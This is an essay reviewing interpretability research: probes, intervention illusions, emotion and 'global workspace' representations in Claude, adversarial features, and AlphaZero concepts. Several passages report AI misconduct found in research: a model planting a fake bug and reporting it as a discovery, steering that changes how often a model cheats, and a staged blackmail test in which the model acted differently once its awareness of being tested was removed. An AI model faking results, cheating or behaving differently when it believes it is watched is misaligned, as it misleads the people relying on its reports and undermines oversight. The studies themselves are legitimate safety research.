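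Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recount that its training statements were affirmative and that its success did not carry over to negated ones. Later researchers did better. Bürger and colleagues, for example, found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. But it is still hard to tell whether a probe detects "true" or "widely believed by experts", because most sentences in such a dataset would get the same label either way.

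The labels can also reflect categories that a person would use but the network does not. In the work on the board game Othello, labelling squares as black or white gave very different results from labelling them relative to the current player. A person looking at the board sees two colours, so black and white are the obvious labels to try.

The rail researcher now has a direction that separates two sets of emails, and she calls it the anger direction. In her write-up she says "the network recognises anger", which a reader may take to mean that the network responds to passengers' distress. Each description implies more than the one before. If the network recognised anger, the direction should respond to an icily polite email but not to a cheerful request for a refund, and she has tested neither. Asking the network to confirm the name wouldn't help much, since Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false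 account of how it does addition.

Finally she strengthens the activation along her direction, and the network offers more refunds. She expected this, so she stops. If nothing had happened, she would probably have checked her code and tried another layer. Looking again at the company's records would have told her more:

| Refunds offered | Asked for money | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Angry emails | 63 of 70 | 1 of 10 |
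| Calm emails | 9 of 10 | 7 of 70 |

The network offers a refund to 90% of the passengers who ask for money and 10% of those who don't, whether they are angry or not. Angry passengers get more refunds only because more of them ask.

### Information that the network does not use

Even if the researcher rewrites her emails so that the probe does detect anger, the network may not use that information to decide on refunds.

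Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found both cases in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They have a method for reading words from the model's activations and for exchanging one word's direction for another's. They gave the model eight short passages without naming the language, and set four kinds of task:

- say which language the passage is in
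- answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it
- continue the passage
- say whether the passage changes language partway through

With a Spanish passage, the researchers could read "Spanish" from the activations in all four tasks. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the famous author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Someone who had only read the activations would have thought that all four tasks relied on the same representation of "Spanish".

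Failing to decode something is also weak evidence that it is absent. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although Gurnee and colleagues could read no numbers from its activations. When they asked it how long a line was, they could read numbers. The model must have had some information about width in the first case too, in a form that the method missed.

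### How an intervention can mislead

To test whether a network uses an activation, changing it is better than just reading it, but this test can still go wrong. Suppose that one activation in the rail network, *a*, is 1 for an angry email and −1 for a calm one, but nothing later in the network uses it. Another activation, *b*, is 0 for every email the company receives, though the network would offer a refund if *b* reached 1. Information about the request for money takes a different route through the network. Plotted as (*a*, *b*), an angry email is at (1, 0) and a calm one at (−1, 0).

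The researcher tests a diagonal direction, along which *a* and *b* rise together. An email's position along it depends on *a* + *b*, which is 1 for the angry email and −1 for the calm one. She moves the calm email along the diagonal until its position matches the angry email's:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Now *b* is 1, and the network offers a refund. It does so because of *b*, which never changes in ordinary use. If she had copied only *a* from the angry email, the output would not have changed. But the result makes it look as if she made a calm email angry and the network responded to the anger.

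In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem. A direction can appear to control a behaviour because it combines a part that carries the information but doesn't affect the output with a "dormant parallel pathway" that can affect the output but is normally inactive. They discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is the one the network uses, and they don't conclude that researchers should give up such interventions. In the rail example, she could check whether *b* ever varies across real emails.

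Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. A researcher who used it as a filter would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions reported in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The arithmetic above shows that an intervention can mislead in this way, but not how often this happens in real models, and the reply gives a reason not to assume that it is common.

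Suppose the researcher deals with these problems and finds that the network offers refunds to exactly the passengers an experienced clerk would choose. This is agreement only at Marr's computational level, so she can't infer from it that the network goes through the clerk's steps. More points of agreement would rule out some algorithms, but they still wouldn't describe how either system works.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

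Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a more serious version of the rail researcher's project, examines representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers steered the model by changing its activations along the directions that represent some of these concepts, which altered how often it cheated on tasks. So the representations can be decoded and also influence the model's behavior, but Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude feels anything.

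Everyday psychology treats an emotion as a state that changes what someone does in many situations. Desperate people cut corners, for example. If steering a model towards "desperate" makes it cheat more, someone who applies this theory to the model will naturally say that it cheats out of something like desperation.

At least two other descriptions would fit such a result. Since Claude learned from human writing, steering might make it continue the text as a desperate character would, just as steering it towards "pirate" might make it write like a pirate. Or the direction might represent a kind of situation in which people are usually desperate, such as having run out of honest options. To tell these apart, researchers could have the model read about a hopeless task that nobody minds failing and a solvable task that a character is frantic about, and see which activates the direction.

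An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on the first of these. When they suppressed the most active of their word directions, Claude's prose became detached and mechanical, both when it described its own stream of consciousness and when it described somebody waiting by the phone for bad news. This is consistent with a general capacity for writing about experience, the model's own or anyone else's, although they didn't test the 171 emotion concepts.

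Engineers may not need to choose between the three descriptions, because someone watching for signs of cheating can monitor the desperation direction under any of them. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, thinks the emotion experiments suggest that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. The lab also calls it debatable whether the models' computations can teach us about those in brains.

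A name for an internal state can mislead even when it comes straight from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues list panic among the emotional reactions they found. In their example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and decided to plant a fake one and report it as a discovery. At the comma where it changed course, the method read out the word "panic". But "kernel panic" is the usual name for a fatal error in a kernel, so the word might have referred to the code. Repeating the scenario with a bug in a calendar app would help to show which reading is right. The method also read out "fake" as the model wrote the verb "add". That word is harder to attribute to the surrounding text, which did not yet contain any word about deception.

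### A global workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues' main claim, which is much broader than any of these examples, is that language models contain something that does much the same job as the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory of the human brain, many specialised processors work in parallel without our being aware of them. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which many other processes can read it. We can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

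They looked for it with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers *h* for each position in the text. A small change to *h* alters the final layer at that position and at later ones, and so alters which tokens the model is likely to produce. For layer *l*, they averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J_l* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h_l*.

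Multiplying an activation by *J_l* and then applying the model's usual step for turning its final layer into words gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across prompts picks out what the model generally tends to produce, not what happens to follow in one prompt. Each token has its own direction, and the J-space consists of the activations that can be built by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

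Several experiments tested whether the J-space does what a workspace should. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude said soccer. After the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it said rugby. To see whether other directions would have worked as well, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which had 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside moved the new answer into the model's top five 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the part outside.

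The J-space also contains intermediate steps in reasoning. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

The spider direction might have worked only because it contained a little of the direction for 8. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' directions. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth, which is hard to explain if those concepts' directions worked only by including the answers. The rail researcher did not run this kind of further test.

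They take no position on subjective experience. They say that the model has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate processors, and that its broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers rather than through the recurrent loops the theory describes. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation with a small reproduction on an open model, likewise says the work does not show whether Claude has experiences.

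A plainer description also fits much of this. Every layer of a language model reads from and writes to the same list of numbers, so anything written there is available to all later layers by design. Since the model can only output tokens, it may be convenient to keep concepts in a shared word code, a format that is easy to turn into words, and to look them up there when a task depends on which concept is involved. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer amplifies J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, so the design alone doesn't explain the special role of these directions. But a heavily used word code would need the same amplification.

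Calling it a workspace should add something, most obviously the theory's more specific predictions, such as limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were in the J-lens at once. But with lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words were there after the model had read only the first few. Gurnee and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the model was representing the category, but thinking "animals" doesn't bring 80 animals to a person's mind.

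Another prediction is ignition, in which one interpretation of an unclear input enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way. The researchers gave the model blends of two countries' names. In the early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model they switched sharply from one country to the other. The researchers found this without using the J-lens. Still, any network that has to choose between two countries to continue a sentence might develop a sharp boundary somewhere, and they say it is unclear whether this is the same as ignition in the brain.

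When they told the model to ignore a concept while it copied out a sentence, the concept appeared in the J-lens more often than when they gave no instruction. They compare this with the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more. But they report that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. An instruction to ignore something has to mention it, so the mention alone may explain the result, even if the model never tried to suppress the concept.

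The broadest evidence comes from removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce, and testing it on fourteen tasks. Some scores hardly changed:

- multiple-choice exam questions
- finding the odd one out
- copying an answer out of a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is acceptable

Claude did much worse at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, questions that need an intermediate step, translation and writing sonnets. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and more automatic processing does not. But Claude had to produce an answer in these tasks, whereas it could choose or copy one in the tasks it still did well. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model produces, so removing those directions might particularly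 impair its ability to produce answers. One result that counts against this explanation is that Claude coped better with maths problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working means producing more words. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding multiple-choice options to the questions that need an intermediate step, and removing the options from the exam.

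Anthropic wrote in its public summary that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That description is too grand for a list that includes trivia and translation, and someone who read only the summary couldn't tell that the division between lost and remaining abilities might be between choosing and producing.

The choice of theory also matters. The experts invited to contribute to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries.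 They were well placed to notice careless use of their theory, but supporters of a different theory of consciousness would probably have asked for different experiments.

### Can internal findings establish a belief?

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model can settle whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers usually list the features a belief should have and look for an internal state that has them. Herrmann and Levinstein say the state should be accurate where we expect the system to be right, be consistent with the system's other beliefs, occur across many topics and guide what the system does.

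However, states other than beliefs can meet these conditions. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides what a person says, has to be fairly consistent and can concern any subject. But it depends on what is at stake in a particular setting, whereas a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings. A probe trained on labelled sentences can't detect this difference, because the sentences don't vary the evidence or the stakes.

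Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many settings, varying the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They use an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce electric fields and adjust them when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals resemble communication, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

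This is a strong argument against inferring beliefs from probes alone. It is weaker against internal methods in general, because researchers can also use those in many settings, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they asked different questions about the same passage. Behaviour alone wouldn't be enough either, since people who watched Hans drew the wrong conclusion from it. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals is worth pursuing and deny only that it provides the largest part of the explanation.

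They also give an example in which an interpreter may have been too reluctant to attribute a human state to a model. When a model plans to end a line of verse with one rhyme, another candidate can still influence the words leading up to it. Williams took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a good fallback open. If so, Williams compared the model with an idealized view of human intention, which is the mistake Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

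### Judging psychological terms by their predictions

A psychological term can be worth using if it leads to correct predictions that nobody would have made without it. Gurnee and colleagues provide a good candidate. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens. If these words meant that the model recognised the scenario as a test, removing the directions for them should make it behave as though the threat were real. After the removal, the model mentioned being tested in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

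The phrase "it recognises the test" was useful here because it predicted a change in the model's behaviour as well as its vocabulary. That change would be weaker evidence for the phrase if removing a similar number of unrelated directions had the same effect. Recognition also explains only part of the behaviour, because the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

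The workspace account led to a more surprising prediction. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted runs improved, though they hadn't trained it on those directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-lens, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

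This is good evidence that the model uses the same representations for speaking and for silent reasoning. But the same prediction follows from a shared word code alone, so it doesn't favour the workspace theory over that rival. A prediction can support the human-style description over the plainer one only if the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

The distinction between believing and accepting leads to a prediction of this kind. Researchers could strengthen only the evidence that the blackmail scenario is staged, then make only the consequences more serious, and measure "fake" and "fictional" each time. If the model believes it is being tested, those measurements should change with the evidence. If they change mainly with the consequences, "accepts" would be the better word.

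## Features and strategies for which humans have no concept

The researcher at the rail company could compare "anger" with "a demand for money" because she had words for both. A network may also rely on a property that has no name. She couldn't write labelled examples of such a property, so she couldn't train a probe to find it. If she sorted the network's units by what they respond to, the ones that detect it would end up under "other". When Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons that matter most for Llama's arithmetic, 9% fitted none of their types. Those neurons may be noisy, or may follow a pattern nobody has thought of.

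Her explanation could still look complete. If anger and demands for money accounted for nine refunds in ten, she would probably assume the tenth was due to chance. She could check by training a second network on only the part she couldn't explain. The second network can't learn anything useful from chance, but it may be able to learn an unnamed pattern. Researchers at MIT ran an experiment of this kind on pictures in 2019.

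### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, wanted to know why a change too faint for people to see can make a network misclassify a picture. They suspected that such changes alter properties that help the network classify ordinary pictures but mean nothing to people.

They defined a feature as any function *f* that gives each picture *x* a number, scaled so that its average is 0. If there are two categories, the label *y* is 1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of *y* *f*(*x*) is above 0, and robust if that average stays above 0 after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every picture. For example, a feature with an average of 0.8 is robust if the adversary can lower that average by only 0.1. A feature with an average of 0.3 is useful but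 non-robust if the adversary can lower it by 0.5, because the average falls to −0.2 and the feature then indicates the wrong category on average.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone. They altered ordinary photographs very slightly until a trained network assigned each one to a chosen wrong category, then labeled each photograph with that category. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now be labeled "deer", and only the faint added pattern connected it with deer. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

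| Labels used in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong, chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong, chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test because, if every cat picture is labeled "deer", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real cats deer and get them all wrong. These networks got 43.7% right, even though a person would have judged every label in their training data to be wrong.

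Two replies proposed other explanations for the results. Gabriel Goh found that the added patterns contain a little visible information about the new label, but this information accounted for only a small amount of accuracy when the labels were random. Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels and passed that knowledge to the second through the wrong labels. According to Buckner, Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. Their reply answers Wallace's objection but doesn't explain where the features came from.

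The results mean that a tidy explanation can leave out part of what a network does. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other property that predicts the label equally well. They argue that methods which favour human-looking explanations hide predictive features. Someone using such a method would see the ears but not know that other features were missing.

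### Real patterns and artefacts

A pattern can predict something without being a property of the thing. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether non-robust features are real properties that people can't perceive or artefacts of the networks. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. When a train passes, for example, its horn seems to drop in pitch although the horn doesn't change. The drop misleads a naive listener, but someone who understands the effect can use it to estimate the train's speed.

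Networks may instead be like birds with four kinds of colour receptor. In Buckner's example, plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to a potential mate. The colour difference is real, and a biologist who ignored it might never understand the mating display.

Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on what it is used for. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. Buckner notes that the overshoot could help a doctor to time a heartbeat, because it marks where the jump is, but it could cause a serious mistake if she used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage.

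One way Buckner suggests to tell the two apart is triangulation, which means asking the same question with many different methods. A pattern that appears across methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them in four ways: using labels, matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy that the same training method reached with ordinary pictures.

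On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every training method, while the non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst one. On a second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features kept 65% when the network was trained with labels but only 14% when it was trained to remove noise. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

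This is evidence for the artefact view, but Li and colleagues also assume that a truly useful feature, such as the ones people use, should help with many kinds of learning. The bird's extra colours might help only with choosing a mate and still be real. Failing the test shows that a pattern is narrow, not that it is an artefact.

#### Interference inside the network

More recent work proposes a mechanism that would produce artefacts. A layer with 500 units can represent thousands of features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Each active feature then slightly affects the readings of others. This rarely matters for ordinary pictures, since most features are inactive, but an adversary can activate many at once. If the direction for "deer" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 60 unrelated features, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the reading for "deer",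 but raising all 60 by that much adds 0.6.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the overlaps between the networks' features. A standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. As the networks' overlaps became more alike, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%.

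Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference could also explain the training experiment. On their account, the faint pattern in the cat picture encodes a mixture of interfering but useful circuits, and the second network benefits from those circuits. If so, the pattern would be an artefact of how networks store their features, although the features themselves might be ordinary. Gorton and Lewis showed that more superposition made toy networks easier to fool. They couldn't run that test on a realistic network because nobody knows how to control superposition there. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as an addition to the older one, and say that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but isn't the only possible cause.

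Adversarial pictures may not all work in the same way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the 2019 result, then checked whether pictures that fooled one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A sizeable share of the pictures with very faint changes affected only the network under attack, but most of those with stronger changes affected the others too. When they flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the pictures, about 95% of standard adversarial pictures kept their wrong label, while about 86% of those designed not to fool the other networks returned to the correct one.

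Crawford and colleagues think that the first kind uses features of the data, and they call the second kind bugs. Their test is good at identifying one network's quirks but less good at identifying artefacts, which five networks with the same design and training could easily share. The 2019 experiment therefore still shows that networks can use patterns we would dismiss as noise, but the later work casts doubt on whether all of these patterns are hidden properties of cats and deer.

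### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a cleaner case because a strategy that wins games is useful whether or not anyone has a name for it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internals for strategies that people might not know.

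Researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along the line of play it preferred with its activations along lines it had rejected, and searched for directions that consistently separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept, but many could be useless, so the researchers applied two filters. They tested whether an earlier, weaker version of the network could learn the concept from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. They also tested whether the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

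Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred play in similar positions, and tried to solve new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new positions than on the first set. Nobody gave them a definition of any concept, so whatever they learned came from examples.

This is encouraging, but four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. A comparison group that studied equally difficult positions unrelated to the concepts would help check this. A grandmaster could also choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason than AlphaZero did. The first filter removed concepts that a weaker network couldn't pick up, so we can probably learn little from the experiment about the strategies hardest for people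 to learn.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. Some words would teach a model exactly what people mean, and others would give people names for concepts the model already has. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it until the model uses the word as intended. Their demonstrations included a word that controls the length of an answer and one that makes answers more varied.

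A word could help because people can use it in a sentence and ask about it, which they can't do with a direction in activation space. In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. These definitions could be wrong, as Claude's account of how it adds was. The researchers tested them by replacing the new word in the prompt with its definition and checking whether the model behaved the same way.

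Some definitions passed. In a few cases the model offered "machine-only synonyms", the researchers' term for words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. An interpreter who read only the definition would probably dismiss such a word as a mistake.

But people already have names for flattery, wrong answers and length. So these tests show that people can attach a new word to a concept and use it to control that concept, but not that they can learn a concept from a model this way when it is unlike any they already had. The chess experiment comes closer to showing that, though it used no words. A next step would be to name each of AlphaZero's concepts and test whether players who learn the name can explain the concept to someone else.

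### Do networks converge on the same representations?

All of this would matter less if capable networks tended to develop the same concepts as each other and as humans. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) defend the claim that networks become more like each other. They argue that pictures and text are both products of one underlying reality, so networks trained on either should come to represent it in increasingly similar ways.

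Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision network represents most similarly, and did the same for the captions with a language model. The more these lists overlap, the more alike the two networks are. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers say they don't know whether the remaining difference is noise or something important.

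Later tests have given mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that one text model's representations can be translated into another's without any examples of the same sentence in both, which would be very hard if the two had little structure in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity go up simply because networks get bigger. With a correction for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The representations of image and text networks still matched to a significant degree in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

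Even strong convergence among networks wouldn't show that they resemble people. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. These networks therefore seem to have converged on features that people don't use. Networks that come to resemble people might do so because people supplied the photographs and wrote the captions used to train them.

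The evidence for some likeness between networks and people is better where neither explanation is available. AlphaZero saw no human games, yet McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could decode many familiar chess concepts from its activations. The results of Li and colleagues also suggest some likeness, since the features that remained useful under all four ways of learning were the ones people can see. Human concepts may therefore be a good place to start, as long as interpreters don't assume that a network has no others.

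### Starting with human categories and revising them

According to Millière and Rathkopf, the philosopher Ali Boyle treats human abilities as "investigative kinds", which researchers use as a template for their first search and not as a list of requirements. A researcher who wants to know whether a network can plan might first look for what people do when they plan, such as considering several options before choosing one. If she finds a process that does only part of this, she has learned something about the network and doesn't have to decide immediately whether it "really" plans.

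Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers who work this way to revise their account of the task, their list of abilities and their understanding of the mechanisms together. Over time, a search that starts from human concepts may end with categories designed for machines. Work on addition has already moved some way in that direction, since people don't normally add by rotation, though they can easily understand the method once someone explains it.

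Buckner finds a similar expectation in the philosopher W. V. Quine. Nelson Goodman had asked why we conclude that emeralds are green rather than "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue after it, since every emerald seen so far fits both. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of which things are alike, and that this sense served our ancestors well enough to deserve some trust. He also thought mature sciences would gradually replace it with whatever categories worked best. Buckner asks whether networks, which don't share our evolutionary history, might offer science a different starting point.

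Several things could stop the drift away from human categories. Interpreters design their tests around categories they already have, so they tend to get results in those categories. When a network doesn't fit one, they can often blame an auxiliary factor and keep the category. Millière and Rathkopf don't provide a rule for when to do this and when to revise the category, so the search could stay near human categories indefinitely. The drift might also stop for a good reason, if the human category predicts the network's behaviour better than any replacement.

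Engineers could also change the network instead of the vocabulary. Ilyas and colleagues think that interpretable models will require building human preferences into training. When they removed most non-robust features from the training pictures, the resulting networks were harder to fool. But Buckner notes that these networks were also less accurate on ordinary pictures, so we may have to give up some accuracy to get a network we can describe.

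### Whether an explanation has to be understood

In a preprint of their article, Millière and Rathkopf describe the goal of the search as "maximally predictive and explanatory mappings" between tasks, abilities and mechanisms. Prediction and explanation can conflict, because a long list of unnamed features might predict a network's behaviour better than any short account but be impossible for anyone to follow.

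Buckner uses the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It beat the best existing analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first international competition. Buckner speculates that it may rely on patterns spread across the whole protein that people can't grasp. Many philosophers think that a successful explanation should produce understanding, and a description in terms of such patterns might never do so. Buckner replies that ease of understanding is only one virtue of an explanation. Others are precision, factual accuracy, holding up under changed conditions and fitting with other theories, and scientists can trade some of one for more of another.

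An explanation of a network can reasonably give up some human understanding in exchange for precision, accuracy and predictive power, but it must keep some minimum. Nobody would accept a complete copy of the network's weights as an explanation, even though it is perfectly precise and accurate and predicts every output, because we still wouldn't know how the network works.

Explaining a feature may require less than it first appears, since people can understand a property without being able to perceive it. A biologist who can't see all the colours a bird sees can measure them with an instrument, predict which mate the bird will choose, and test the prediction by painting feathers. Similarly, an interpreter could explain an unnamed feature if she knows what activates it, what it affects and what happens when she removes it, even if she never learns to see the pattern herself. If her description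 is so long that nobody can say which part mattered for a given output, she can use it to predict what the network will do, but she still needs an explanation.

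## Whether interpreters are biased systematically, and how to control for it

An interpreter who starts from human categories will sometimes get a network wrong, but that doesn't make interpreters biased as a group. People who say that they are biased may be making any of three claims:

- Interpreters make individual errors, such as crediting a network with a human mechanism it lacks or denying it an ability it has.
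- Their errors lean one way.
- An inclination in the interpreters causes the lean.

One clear case is enough to show that errors occur, and Shojaee and colleagues' unsolvable River Crossing puzzles provide one.

Showing that interpreters err more in one direction requires a representative set of judgements about networks whose workings are known. The published examples aren't representative, because critics chose them to illustrate an error. It also requires comparing error rates, because raw counts can mislead. Suppose that only 10 of 100 networks work in a human-like way, and that an interpreter misjudges 10% of those and 10% of the rest. She will wrongly call nine networks human-like and wrongly deny that one is, although she is equally accurate about both kinds.

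Even if interpretations are systematically biased, the bias might come from the methods rather than the interpreters. Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use, so anyone who relies on them will tend to attribute too much to the network, whatever they are inclined to believe. To show that the bias comes from interpreters, researchers would have to vary the interpreters' expectations while keeping the evidence the same. Nobody seems to have done this with people who interpret networks. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from psychology, the history of animal research and the vocabulary interpreters use.

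### Counting anthropomorphic words

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers write about their systems in language that would suit a person. They used AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes a sentence about, say, "the model", hides those words, and uses a language model called RoBERTa to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

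*A* = log [(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it)].

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.3 and "it" has 0.1, the score is log 3, which is above zero, so the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract if it contained at least one such sentence.

| Abstracts | Period | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints | 2023–2024 | 34% | 40% |
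| Preprints about large language models | 2023–2024 | over 40% | 48% |
| Papers on language processing | 2007–2022 | 5% | 11% |

The preprint figures should be read with some caution, because the published graph of the same data has an axis that runs only from 12% to 30%. The text and the graph both show that the share rose, but its level is uncertain. Among language-processing papers, those on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates.

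Anthropomorphic vocabulary doesn't show that anyone drew a mistaken conclusion. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand", "mislead" and "hallucinate", but also "achieve", "require" and "train". "The model memorises some of its training text" uses a human verb and is well supported. "The model does not understand negation" also uses a human verb, but it denies the model an ability. An interpreter could also wrongly report that "layer 12 implements a carry", which nobody would say of a person.

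Slightly longer abstracts could also explain the whole rise among preprints. If every sentence has a 5% chance of scoring above zero, 34% of eight-sentence abstracts will contain at least one that does, compared with 40% of ten-sentence abstracts. There is no particular reason to think that abstracts grew that much, but the count doesn't correct for length.

Ibrahim and Cheng also argue that human-like assumptions, such as that models should reason in language, limit what researchers try. Hao and colleagues instead had a model feed its last internal state back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. The success of such methods shows that there are alternatives, but not that bias made people overlook them. Researchers may have tried words first because the training data consists of words. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human analogies have been useful, and want researchers to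 use them alongside approaches that don't rely on them.

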